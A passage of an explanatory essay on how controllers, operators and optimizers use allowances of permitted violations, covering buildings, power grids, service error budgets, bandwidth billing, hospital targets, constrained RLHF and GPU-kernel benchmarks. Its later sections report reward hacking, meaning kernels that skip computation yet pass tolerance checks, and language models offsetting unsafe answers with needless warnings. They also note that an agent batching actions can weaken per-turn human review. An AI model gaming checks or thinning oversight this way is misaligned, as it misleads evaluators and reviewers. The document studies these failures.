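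Further violations also saved less and less energy. In the office, raising the target from 1.25 to 5 per cent saved about 1.1 percentage points of energy per point of allowance, while raising it from 5 to 20 per cent saved about 0.17.

Shi and colleagues tested seven target violation rates in the simulated buildings. The actual rate rose with the target until the limit no longer constrained the controller. At a target of 25 per cent, the actual rate was only about 18 per cent in all three buildings, close to the 18 to 21 per cent for a version that kept no margin for forecast errors.

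During two mild weeks in May, the balance rose until the lecture hall's controller dropped its margin entirely. Violations still stayed below 5 per cent, because making the hall uncomfortable would have taken extra energy. The controller removes its margin when it has allowance left, but its objective doesn't reward discomfort. The boundary-seeking training method described earlier would have pushed the violation rate up to the limit anyway.

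The real-world comparison is the weakest part of the study. It covers six days with the 5 per cent target and four with the default controller, about a month apart. Shi and colleagues chose periods with nearly the same outdoor temperature, but sunlight was somewhat stronger during the test of the new controller, which would have increased the need for cooling. The saving is therefore credible, but 20.5 per cent is a rough estimate.

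### Thirty minutes over the limit on the power grid

Electricity grids have time allowances too, but human operators usually decide how to use them. In North America, each balancing authority keeps generation in its area matched to demand and to planned exchanges with its neighbours. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Standard BAL-001-2* limits the imbalance and allows an authority to exceed the limit for no more than 30 consecutive minutes. The limit tightens as the grid's frequency drifts from 60 hertz. For one large authority, it falls from about 2,260 megawatts at a deviation of 0.001 hertz to 113 megawatts at 0.02 hertz.

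This rule sets a deadline for recovery but no minimum time within the limit afterward, so on its own it would let an authority exceed the limit for 30 minutes in every 31, or 97 per cent of the time. A separate requirement in the standard scores control performance over 12 months and would probably catch this pattern.

The western grid began testing the rule in March 2010. Participants eventually served about 90 per cent of demand, according to the Western Electricity Coordinating Council's *NERC Reliability-Based Control Field Trial Draft Report* (2015). The average one-minute frequency error rose from 10 millihertz in 2009 to 18 in 2013, with the largest jump when the trial began. This suggests operators balanced their areas less tightly once the rules allowed it. But the trial had no control group, and the frequency error doesn't measure how long operators stayed over the limit.

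Operators broke the 30-minute rule 23 times in 2011, 8 times in 2012 and 7 times in 2013. Most of the reasons they gave were disturbances, such as storms, sudden changes in wind power and generators that responded slowly. But one authority had too much power in the hour before the morning rise in demand because it had scheduled many generators to run at minimum output so that they would be ready. It had a good operational reason for that schedule, but the excess was more predictable than a disturbance.

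More recent data suggest that long exceedances are concentrated in a few authorities. WECC's *Indicator 5* reports that in the third quarter of 2024, only 11 authorities had any exceedance lasting more than 20 minutes, and two of them had 42 and 14. The first averaged nearly one every two days, which is hard to explain by rare emergencies. Slow generators or volatile wind power could explain it as easily as a choice to use the allowed time. If operators were timing their returns to the deadline, many exceedances should end just before the 30th minute, so a distribution of durations would be more informative than these counts.

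The looser limits also affected flows on transmission lines, which the balancing rule doesn't measure, because an imbalance sends unplanned power over those lines. WECC found that larger imbalances contributed to about 33 per cent of the cases it studied in which power flow exceeded a transmission limit, and were a major cause of about 17 per cent. In many of these cases, the regional coordinator had to ask the authorities responsible to return to the older, tighter limit.

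### When is it harmless to use the whole allowance?

Using a whole allowance does no more harm than the rule's designer accepted if three conditions hold. The harm must be proportional to the total the rule limits, so it doesn't matter which violations the optimizer chooses. It must be reversible, so damage doesn't carry over when the allowance renews. And it must not depend on whether violations are spread out or clustered.

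Room comfort comes close to meeting these conditions. A cold room can be warmed again, and if the severity figures above are totals for each test, the school was on average only about 0.06 degrees outside its comfort range during violations. But the rule limits how long the temperature is out of range, not how far. The house and the school spent similar shares of time in violation, although the severity was about 30 times higher in the school. The rule also allows violations to cluster. After two weeks without a violation, a building could be too cold for 17 hours in a row and still have spent less than 5 per cent of the whole period in violation. Students in a lecture hall might put up with that, but it could be dangerous in a care home.

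Fatigue in wind-turbine blades is irreversible. Schildbach and colleagues give it as an example of a harm that suits an average limit, because the blades won't last as long as planned if high stress occurs too often. Engineers usually calculate fatigue by adding up the damage from each load cycle regardless of order, so clustering matters little, but severity matters a great deal. For glass-fibre blades, damage per cycle rises with roughly the tenth power of stress, so 20 per cent more stress does about six times the damage. If the limit applied only to the number of high-stress moments, an optimizer could choose the most damaging ones. A limit on calculated damage avoids this, but it has to cover the blade's whole life, because a yearly allowance that kept renewing would eventually permit failure.

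TheKEY temperature of an overloaded power line depends on how the overloads are spaced as well as their total duration. Suppose an overload would eventually heat a line by 40 degrees, and the line covers about 63 per cent of that rise in the first ten minutes. A five-minute overload heats it by about 16 degrees, and a 30-minute overload by 38. Six five-minute overloads also total 30 minutes, but with long gaps between them the line never heats by more than about 16 degrees. If the gaps last only five minutes, the line doesn't cool fully and the peaks climb to about 25 degrees. If heating the line by more than 20 degrees may make it sag too close to the ground or permanently lose strength, only the overloads with long gaps are safe.

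Even when a harm meets all three conditions, using the full allowance can be a mistake if it was meant as a reserve. If a building has already used its 5 per cent to save energy and its heat pump then breaks down, the cold hours that follow will take it over the limit. The backup controller can't prevent this because it relies on the same heat pump.

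## What happens when service targets allow a quota of failures?

No online service works all the time, so the companies that run these services also set allowances for failure. Some plan in advance how to use up their allowance. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's reliability handbook, defines the usual terms. A service-level indicator is a measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for that measurement, such as 99.9 per cent. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences, such as a refund, to missing the target.

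The error budget is 100 per cent minus the target. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of a service with a 99.9 per cent target that receives 3 million requests in four weeks. It may fail 3,000 of them, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget. Over 30 days, the same target allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure.

### Fixed and rolling windows

If the budget resets every 30 days, a service can be down for the last 43.2 minutes of one period and the first 43.2 minutes of the next. It meets its target in both periods despite being down for 86.4 consecutive minutes. A rolling window always counts failures over the most recent 30 days, so any outage longer than 43.2 minutes misses the target. A rolling window works like the weakly hard constraints used for control programs, with minutes in place of steps.

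Limits on request rates have the same weakness. If a server accepts up to 100 requests a minute from each client and restarts the count every minute, a client can send 100 requests in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next, so the server has to handle 200 requests in two seconds. With a rolling count of the past 60 seconds, it would refuse the second hundred.

A reset also gives an operator with a risky update a reason to release it on the last day of a fixed period, when any unused minutes are about to expire. In a rolling window, each minute of failure counts against the budget for the next 30 days, so using a minute always leaves fewer for later. But rolling windows don't lower the total downtime allowed over the long run. A service can fail for 43.2 minutes, wait for that outage to drop out of the window, and fail again.

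Google recommends a four-week rolling window for general use, because users who suffer a large outage on the last day of a month still remember it when the next month begins. A window of whole weeks also always contains the same number of weekends, when traffic may differ. Calendar periods fit business planning better, so Google adds quarterly summaries.

### Using the budget for new releases

*Embracing Risk* describes Google's availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. Google wants each service to do slightly better than the target, but not much better, because extra reliability takes money and engineers away from new features. Users may not notice the improvement anyway, since someone whose phone works 99 per cent of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99 or 99.999 per cent of the time.

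Google illustrates the trade-off with a service that earns $1 million and whose requests are all equally valuable. Raising its availability from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would add about $900 in revenue, so the improvement is worth making only if it costs less than that. A Lagrange multiplier expresses the same trade-off between a tighter limit and the reward given up to meet it.

Developers use the budget of allowed failures mainly to make changes, which Google identifies as the largest source of outages. They may release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, according to *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017), the service freezes changes until the period resets or old failures drop out of the rolling window. The freeze exempts urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the failures. The prospect of a freeze gives developers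 a reason to test carefully, but only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch.

Services are meant to use most of their failure budget, but this can leave too little for an unexpected failure, as with the heated building that had no allowance left when its heat pump broke down. Treynor and colleagues handle this by dividing the budget in advance. In their example, a service with a 99.99 per cent target can fail for 53 minutes a year. It depends on five other systems, each with a 99.999 per cent target, so it reserves 26 minutes for their failures and keeps 27 for its own.

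The service's engineers expect one full outage a year and three partial outages that each affect a fifth of the service. Together these do as much damage as 1.6 full outages, so the engineers have about 17 minutes to detect and fix each outage. If they can't work that fast, they can make outages rarer or limit how much of the service each one affects.

Network failures and other accidents use up the same budget as bad releases, so after a large accident developers have to release less for the rest of the quarter. That protects users if the accident comes early, but if it comes after developers have used the budget, the service misses its target and freezing releases can't undo that.

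An error budget also counts failures regardless of how much harm they do. Google compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. One sometimes prevents profile pictures from loading, while the other shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google would shut the service down while it fixed the second fault, although the shutdown would use far more of the budget than letting the leak continue. Treynor and colleagues exclude pacemakers and antilock brakes from their advice to aim for less than perfect reliability.

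### Planned outages of a service that was too reliable

Google's Chubby is a lock service, which programs on different machines use to coordinate, for example by agreeing which one is in charge of a task. Its global version, which has copies in several regions, failed so rarely that engineers designed other services as if it would never fail. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways users could see.

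Google responded by making Chubby less reliable. In any quarter when real failures haven't pushed its availability below the target, engineers deliberately take it down. Any service that can't work without Chubby then breaks during a controlled outage, soon after someone adds the dependency.

In most of the earlier examples, slack was either a useful reserve or a missed chance to earn more reward. Chubby's slack did harm because other teams came to rely on reliability that nobody had promised. Treynor and colleagues advise that a service's critical dependencies should fail only about a tenth as often as the service is allowed to. A team can easily break this rule without noticing if it judges a dependency by its recent record instead of its target.

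Planned outages suit Chubby because the teams that use it can redesign their services to survive without it. If users can't adapt, a planned outage only adds to the harm. Any planned outage also leaves less budget for real failures, so there is a case for holding it late in the quarter.

### Many short failures or one long one

*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) compares a service that fails for 10 seconds at the start of every hour with one that fails for six hours once a quarter. Over 90 days, both are down for six hours, so both have 99.72 per cent availability. Users can usually just try again after a 10-second failure, but they lose most of a working day to a six-hour one.

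To distinguish the two, Hauer and colleagues calculate availability over windows of many lengths and report the worst window of each length:

$$\mathrm{MCR}(w)=\min_{t}\,A(t,\,t+w)$$

Here *w* is the length of the window and *A* is the availability between its start and end. MCR stands for minimal cumulative ratio. For the two services, it gives these results:

| Window length | Down 10 seconds every hour | Down six hours once |
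|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83.3% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 99.72% | 0% |
| 1 day | 99.72% | 75% |
| 90 days | 99.72% | 99.72% |

Hauer and colleagues prove that multiplying the length of the measurement window by a whole number can't lower the worst availability in any window. If every hour has an availability of at least 99 per cent, so does every day. The reverse isn't true, so a good monthly figure guarantees little about any particular hour.

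Google Drive and the messaging service Hangouts had the same overall availability in one month, so a monthly error budget would have treated them alike. But most of Hangouts' unavailability came from one episode of about four hours, while Drive had many short failures spread through the month, which would keep recurring until engineers fixed their cause.

How an operator counts failures matters as much as the time window. Many services report the share of requests that succeed, which can understate an outage because users often send fewer requests while the service is down. Suppose users send 60 requests an hour while a service works and 6 an hour while it is down. If it works for three hours and then fails for three, 180 of 198 requests succeed, a success rate of 91 per cent, although the service was down half the time. Automatic retries can instead make a failure look worse. In one case,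 an outside application kept retrying failed requests for a handful of Gmail users, which made a large customer's success rate look much worse than what most of its staff experienced.

Hauer and colleagues measure time rather than the success rate of requests. The time between two of a user's requests counts as uptime if the first request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. They ignore long gaps, which for Gmail means more than 30 minutes. Measuring time also stops heavy users from dominating the result. In one large group, 1 per cent of users generated 62 per cent of the activity, so the success rate mostly reflected their requests.

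A threshold for downtime can hide failures completely. The agreement for G Suite, Google's package of office software, counted a period as downtime only if more than 5 per cent of user requests failed. A service could therefore fail one request in 25 all month and record no downtime. Above the threshold, a failure rate of 6 per cent counted the same as one of 99 per cent. Hauer and colleagues point out this defect but don't suggest that Google took advantage of it.

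### Sending traffic when it is free

The clearest case of an optimizer built around an allowance is in the market for internet bandwidth. *Volume-based Transit Pricing* (Raja, Dhamdhere and colleagues) describes the industry's standard method, 95th-percentile billing. The provider measures the traffic on a customer's link every five minutes for a month, ignores the busiest 5 per cent of measurements, and charges for the highest that remains. A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute intervals, so the busiest 432, or 36 hours, don't affect the bill.

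The method is simple and roughly measures the load a customer puts on the network, ignoring a few bursts. But a customer with several links can create bursts on purpose. Suppose a company sends a steady 100 units of traffic over 20 links at the same price per unit. If it divides the traffic evenly, each link carries 5 units and the company pays for 100 units.

The company can instead rotate a heavy load among the links. At any time, one link carries 43 units while the other 19 carry 3 each, which still adds up to 100. Each link carries the heavy load for 36 hours a month, and because those hours don't count, it is billed for 3 units. The company now pays for 60 units instead of 100, although its total traffic never changes. Because each bill covers a calendar month, a link could even carry the heavy load for 72 hours in a row, with 36 hours on each side of the month's end.

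Real networks are harder to schedule because demand varies, links have limited capacity and a detour may slow the connection. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effective Cloud Edge Traffic Engineering with Cascara*, present a scheduler that handles these problems. Cascara uses the fact that a large cloud company often has many links with nearly the same delay to a given group of clients. In tests on a commercial cloud provider's traffic, it cut bandwidth costs at each site by 11 to 50 per cent and added at most 3 milliseconds to clients' delays.

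Lin, Lv and colleagues (2025) explain in *Oceanus* how schedulers of this kind work. At the start of the month, the scheduler estimates demand and sets a planned billing level for each link or server site. Cascara uses the previous month's traffic as its estimate. When demand exceeds what the planned levels can carry, the scheduler picks some sites to go above their levels, which uses up their free intervals.

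Lin and colleagues replayed three months of traffic from a network with more than 2,300 sites that deliver web content and video. Cascara's expected saving was 38.1 per cent of bandwidth costs, but it saved only 21.6 per cent. They attribute the gap between the best possible saving and the actual one to three kinds of uncertainty. Demand can change a lot from month to month. The scheduler sometimes has to depart from its plan to keep delays within the limits promised to customers. Traffic may also surge unexpectedly, or take time to move after the scheduler redirects it.

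These errors are expensive because once a site has used its 432 free intervals, the next busy interval sets the bill for the whole month. At one site, too much traffic in 0.1 per cent of intervals, about 45 minutes, raised the billed level from 10 to 72 per cent of capacity. Without the surges and delays, the billed level would have been 26 per cent. A scheduler that plans to use every free interval therefore has no protection against a mistake near the end of the month.

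Oceanus reduces these errors by revising its plan more often and by exchanging information between the parts that plan costs and direct traffic. When it has to exceed a planned level, it picks the site where doing so is likely to add least to future costs. It achieved 79.4 per cent of the best possible saving, compared with 51.5 per cent for Cascara. Lin and colleagues also report that it cut bandwidth costs by 21.4 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent for Cascara. The two comparisons must use different baselines, because Oceanus's relative advantage is much larger in the second.

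The 95th-percentile rule sets a price, not a safety limit. A customer that exceeds its planned level pays more, and the provider can change its prices if it dislikes the result. Cascara shows how thoroughly an optimizer can use an allowance, but the harm is mostly about who pays for the network.

Even as a pricing method, the rule poorly reflects the load a customer causes, because it ignores when the customer's busy periods occur. Extra traffic at a quiet time costs the provider little, but the same traffic at the busiest time may force it to build more capacity. In January 2012, about 16 per cent of the customers of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, had low bills relative to how often their busy periods coincided with the network's. Another 15 per cent had relatively high bills and little overlap. Raja and colleagues suggest that bills should reflect a customer's traffic during the provider's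 busiest intervals. A scheduler would then gain less by moving its bursts into those intervals.

### The four-hour target in English hospitals

People also respond to quotas. From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and in 2010 the government lowered the requirement to 95 per cent. The target had two allowances, a time limit for each patient and a quota of patients who could exceed it.

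Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found a very large cluster of patients who left the emergency department right at the four-hour limit (*Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, 2019). Hospitals had strong incentives to meet the limit. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results, and in 2011/12, a hospital that missed the 95 per cent target in a given week had to pay about $300 for every patient who waited too long, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Many hospitals also had computer systems that warned staff as a patient approached the limit.

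An average department saw about 1,500 patients a week, so it could keep 75 of them for more than four hours without a fine. With one more late patient, it would owe $300 for each of the 76, or $22,800. Staff often finished with patients just before the four-hour limit, but hospitals don't seem to have deliberately used up the quota of late patients by aiming for exactly 95 per cent. People who worked in or regulated the hospitals told Gruber and colleagues that hospitals tried to treat as many patients as possible within four hours every day.

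Gruber and colleagues estimated how long patients would have waited without the target and concluded that it shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. Patients who left within four hours but would otherwise have stayed longer saved an average of 59 minutes.

The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. Many of the extra admissions involved so little further treatment that they appear to have been a way to meet the time limit. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* reports other complaints, including "gaming", "cheating" and lost opportunities to train doctors.

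Despite all this, the target appears to have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues estimate that it reduced deaths within 30 days by 14 per cent among the patients whose waits it affected. After a year, the reduction was 3 per cent, partly because more of these patients would have died by then in any case.

Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to find out whether shorter waits or extra admissions caused the improvement. The target's effects on waits and deaths differed between patients with more and less severe conditions, but its effect on their chances of admission was similar. Its effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were when patients arrived, but its effects on waits and deaths hardly did. This suggests that shorter waits reduced deaths.

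No English hospitals were exempt from the target, so none could serve as a comparison. Gruber and colleagues' estimate instead assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through before the limit were otherwise similar to those who stayed longer. The two groups looked similar on the characteristics the researchers could check, but doctors may have noticed differences that the records don't contain. The evidence is still good enough to show that a cluster at a limit doesn't by itself mean that a rule has failed. If the target's purpose was to treat patients sooner, staff who hurried to beat the deadline were largely serving it.

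The four-hour target gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient has missed the deadline, because a patient who waits five hours and one who waits twelve both count as one late patient. This mattered more as late patients became more common. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports an average of 1.1 million waits of more than four hours a year between 2011/12 and 2015/16, about 400,000 more than the target allowed.

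### Using an allowance or avoiding measurement

Gaps in measurement let people commit violations that nobody counts, unlike those permitted under a quota. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied places in the United States where air-quality monitors ran on a regular schedule of one day in every six. Using satellite data, it found that the air was significantly worse on the days when the monitors were off.

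The difference came from a temporary reduction in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped organize the reductions. The schedule existed to save on measurement and didn't permit more pollution on the other five days.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would change if someone measured everything. Cascara's bills would stay the same, because providers already record every five-minute interval. A city that reduced pollution only on monitored days would show higher pollution, and might turn out to have broken the standard. A bank that under-reports its risk is also avoiding measurement.

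The hospital records could reflect both false departure times and unnecessary admissions. Better measurement would expose any false times, although false records alone couldn't have reduced deaths. An unnecessary admission at three hours and 55 minutes is harder to detect because the patient has left the emergency department on time. An inspector would have to check whether the patient needed a hospital bed.

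## Do language models trade violations within an allowance?

A common safety constraint for language models limits the average harm of a model's answers, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. The four-hour hospital target doesn't allow this kind of offset, because it counts each late patient no matter how quickly others are treated.

For a language model, the policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, describe an extension called Safe RLHF. It uses a reward model *R* to score helpfulness and a separate cost model *C* to score harm, and then solves

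$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le 0$$

The averages are over prompts and answers. The KL term penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, π_ref, and β sets how strongly. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats a limit on average cost as the standard approach.

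In the robot tasks, costs are never negative, so an average limit of zero bans all violations. For language models, zero is the line between safe and unsafe answers, and safe answers can score far below it, which lets them offset unsafe ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. One answer has a cost of −10 and the other a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although its second answer is unsafe. The second cost could double to 10 before the average reached the limit.

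The optimal policy shows why training has no reason to avoid this. In the notation used here, a theorem by Wachi and colleagues gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda^* C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The multiplier λ* gives cost the same weight for every prompt, whether the cost is above or below zero. Lowering a cost from −8 to −10 therefore improves the objective as much as lowering one from 1 to −1, although only the second change makes an unsafe answer safe. A model can offset the cost of a harmful answer by adding needless warnings to a harmless one. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation.

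### Charging only for unsafe answers

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), gives no credit for costs below zero:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max\{C(x,y),0\}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the two-prompt example, the average charge is now 2.5 instead of −2.5. This is the expected excess that Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit, with a budget of zero. It prevents answers from offsetting each other, just as the positive-part total does for training rounds.

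In each round, the training program sorts a batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It trains the model on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost. The penalty λ then rises in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a ceiling, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with Wachi and colleagues' SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. They used the cost model to evaluate answers to test prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts. They used GPT-4 to evaluate answers to a sample of those test prompts and to four other prompt sets, most of them built around dangerous or hateful requests.

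| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
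| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

After training with Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B easily met the average limit while giving unsafe answers to more than 9 per cent of prompts. Safe answers to other prompts offset the unsafe ones in the average. But the model's mean cost was −12.50, and it would have been near zero if the model had traded its whole allowance for helpfulness. The model was also less helpful than before training, so its unsafe answers look more like training failures than violations exchanged for reward.

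One reason for the slack may be a training setting. In the Llama run with Safe RLHF, the program kept the penalty weight at 1 or above, so training continued to push costs down after the model had met the limit. With SACPO, the Llama model instead exceeded the limit on average cost, with a mean of 4.12.

Better evidence of compensation comes from training runs on Alpaca-7B. Peng and colleagues chose some of the prompts so that the model's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model safer. Late in training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO. Peng and colleagues repeated the runs with five random seeds.

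The final comparison in the table is less controlled. Other groups had trained and released the Alpaca baselines, and in the Llama runs RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF. The safety rates from the two judges also differ widely. Some of that gap comes from the different prompts, but training had also optimized the answers against the cost model, so the cost model's safety rates are probably too high.

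Nobody appears to have published a replication on newer or larger models. Later work has not settled on penalizing answers individually. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies the rectification to the average cost, so the penalty is zero whenever the average meets the limit, as it does in the two-prompt example. It argues that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible answers, which would make training brittle. That is a fair objection to an absolute ban, but RePO's requirement is much softer because it only penalizes the average of the positive costs.

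*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does bring language models to the limit. A model generates several answers to each prompt, and a program picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. With Llama and Qwen models, a λ that was too low pushed the average cost over the limit, and one that was too high reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. The calibrated value put the average cost at the limit. Unless every answer costs exactly that much, some must be above the limit and others below it to compensate.

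### Agents with spending budgets

A language-model agent works on a task over many steps, so it can also decide when to use an allowance. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work within resource budgets. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, the agents wrote code to carry out a user's requests. Each agent had a budget for one resource, either generated text, calls to the apps or turns. Agents in BabyAI, a text-based grid world, had a budget of turns.

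These budgets don't limit harm. An agent that uses every permitted turn to finish a task is doing what the designer wanted, so the study is evidence of how agents respond to an allowance, not of whether they exploit safety rules.

The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. At every turn, they received a message with their total and remaining budget. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven training objectives, one of which ignored the budget. The table gives the reward for a successful run under eight of the others, calculated from their formulas. The last column shows how far, in percentage points, a method's rate of success within budget fell below the best method's rate at the same budget, on average.

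| Training reward | Half the budget used | All of it used | 10% over | 100% over | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off at the limit | 1 | 1 | Run stops | Run stops | 7.56 |
| No reward if over | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Fixed penalty if over | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Steady pressure from the first step | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Gradual penalty, linear | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 14.01 |
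| Gradual penalty, steeper | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 3.82 |
| Learned price, at its maximum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7.46 |
| Learned price plus linear penalty, at maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 2.92 |

Most of these rewards give an agent no reason to save budget, because a success that uses all of it earns as much as one that uses half. Steady pressure is the exception, but it didn't produce more successes within budget than withholding the reward from runs that went over.

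The linear penalty barely reduces the reward for a success slightly over budget. Even a success at twice the budget earns 0.5, while a failure within budget earns nothing, so an agent gains by carrying on past the limit. Under the fixed penalty, a success over budget earns less than a failure within it, so an agent that is unsure of finishing within budget does better to stop and fail. Agents trained this way generally kept to their budgets most often but completed fewer tasks.

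A hard cut-off guarantees compliance during training, but the agent never experiences what happens beyond the limit. Agents that could overspend, but earned no reward if they did, learned to succeed within budget more often than agents that were cut off. When they did overspend, it tended to be by comparatively little, although a small overspend earned no more reward than a large one.

The learned penalty weight works like a Lagrange multiplier on the share of runs that exceed the budget. Lamb and colleagues use a separate weight for each budget, because a single constraint over all of them would let an agent break tight budgets and make up for it by complying with generous ones. Within each budget, an agent could still exceed the limit on hard tasks if it complied on enough easy ones. The weight is also capped, so the agent may exceed the budget more often than the constraint permits.

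Agents trained on these rewards generally used more turns and generated more text when the stated budget for each was larger. An agent trained on success alone saw the same messages but used about the same amount whatever the budget. Because the same trained policy was run under all the budgets, this shows that the agent itself responds to the allowance. The robot experiments could not establish this. App calls changed much less with the budget and depended mostly on how hard the task was.

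The agents also made more app calls per turn when they had fewer turns, since the turn budget does not limit calls within a turn. With a budget of 10 turns, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls per turn, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The instructions recommended combining calls, so this was intended use. But if the designer had limited turns so that a person could review the agent's work between them, combining calls would weaken the safeguard, because each review would cover more actions.

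Most of the comparisons use one training run per method, so the ranking of the best few methods could easily change with more runs. No method stayed within every budget, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict limit still needs an external cut-off.

### Programs that pass within a tolerance

Automatic checks of computer programs often contain a small allowance too. A GPU kernel is a program that runs a calculation in parallel on a graphics chip. KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, tests whether language models can write kernels that are faster than the standard versions. Correct kernels can give slightly different results because they round numbers or add them in a different order, so the check accepts an output ŷ when it is close enough to the reference value *y*:

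$$|\hat y-y|\le\tau+\tau\,|y|$$

The tolerance τ is an allowance for rounding error. A kernel that uses it to skip part of the calculation exploits it.

*How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports two such kernels among its own results. The task was softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each row had 393,216 entries, so a typical share was about 0.0000025, while the tolerance was 0.01. One kernel processed each row in blocks of 1,024, which made the shares 384 times too large on average. They were still only about 0.001, so the kernel passed, with a speedup of 1.741 times. Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days.

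The other kernel wrote only 0.3 per cent of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. They investigated it because that speed was physically impossible. An output of all zeros would pass 4 of the 60 problems they examined.

Both kernels came from ordinary sampling, without training on the benchmark's score, so they may be bugs. They still defeat the purpose of the tolerance. If a developer used the score as a training reward, training would favour kernels like these, because skipping work is an easy way to run faster.

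Lowering the tolerance for every problem would also reject correct kernels. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate that legitimate rounding errors can reach about 0.0006. When they tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of the simplest problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure the error relative to the size of the correct output, so an output of all zeros has an error of 100 per cent. They also check properties that a correct answer must have, such as softmax rows that add up to 1.

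Some wrong kernels would pass even a much tighter tolerance. Zhang and colleagues found one, written by the model Kimi K2.6, that averages about a billion entries but matches each row of predictions with the wrong labels. Because the test inputs are random, the mistakes nearly cancel. On the standard inputs, the wrong average should differ from the right one by only about 0.00001, so a tolerance of 0.0001 would not catch it. Testing on inputs with some pattern in them would reveal the error.

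Such cases seem to be rare when the tests are good. Zhang and colleagues examined 453 fast kernels that had passed a stricter set of tests. Two language models used as judges both flagged six kernels as suspicious, and a manual review confirmed four of them as shortcuts. The models' classifications differed on another 42, so the true number could be higher.

A kernel that does the correct arithmetic can also use the tolerance to round its intermediate results more coarsely, which can save time. The check in *ForgeMegakernel* (2026) allows an error of 0.02, about ten times the rounding step of the 16-bit number format it uses, so such a kernel could still pass. *ForgeMegakernel* measures this extra rounding separately and rejects kernels that adopt more than half of it.

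The effect of small errors depends on which model the kernel runs in. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) replaced kernels inside working models. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model, fell by at most 0.03 percentage points in half-precision tests, but the worst losses for ConvNeXT-Base, another image model, were between 30 and 52 points.

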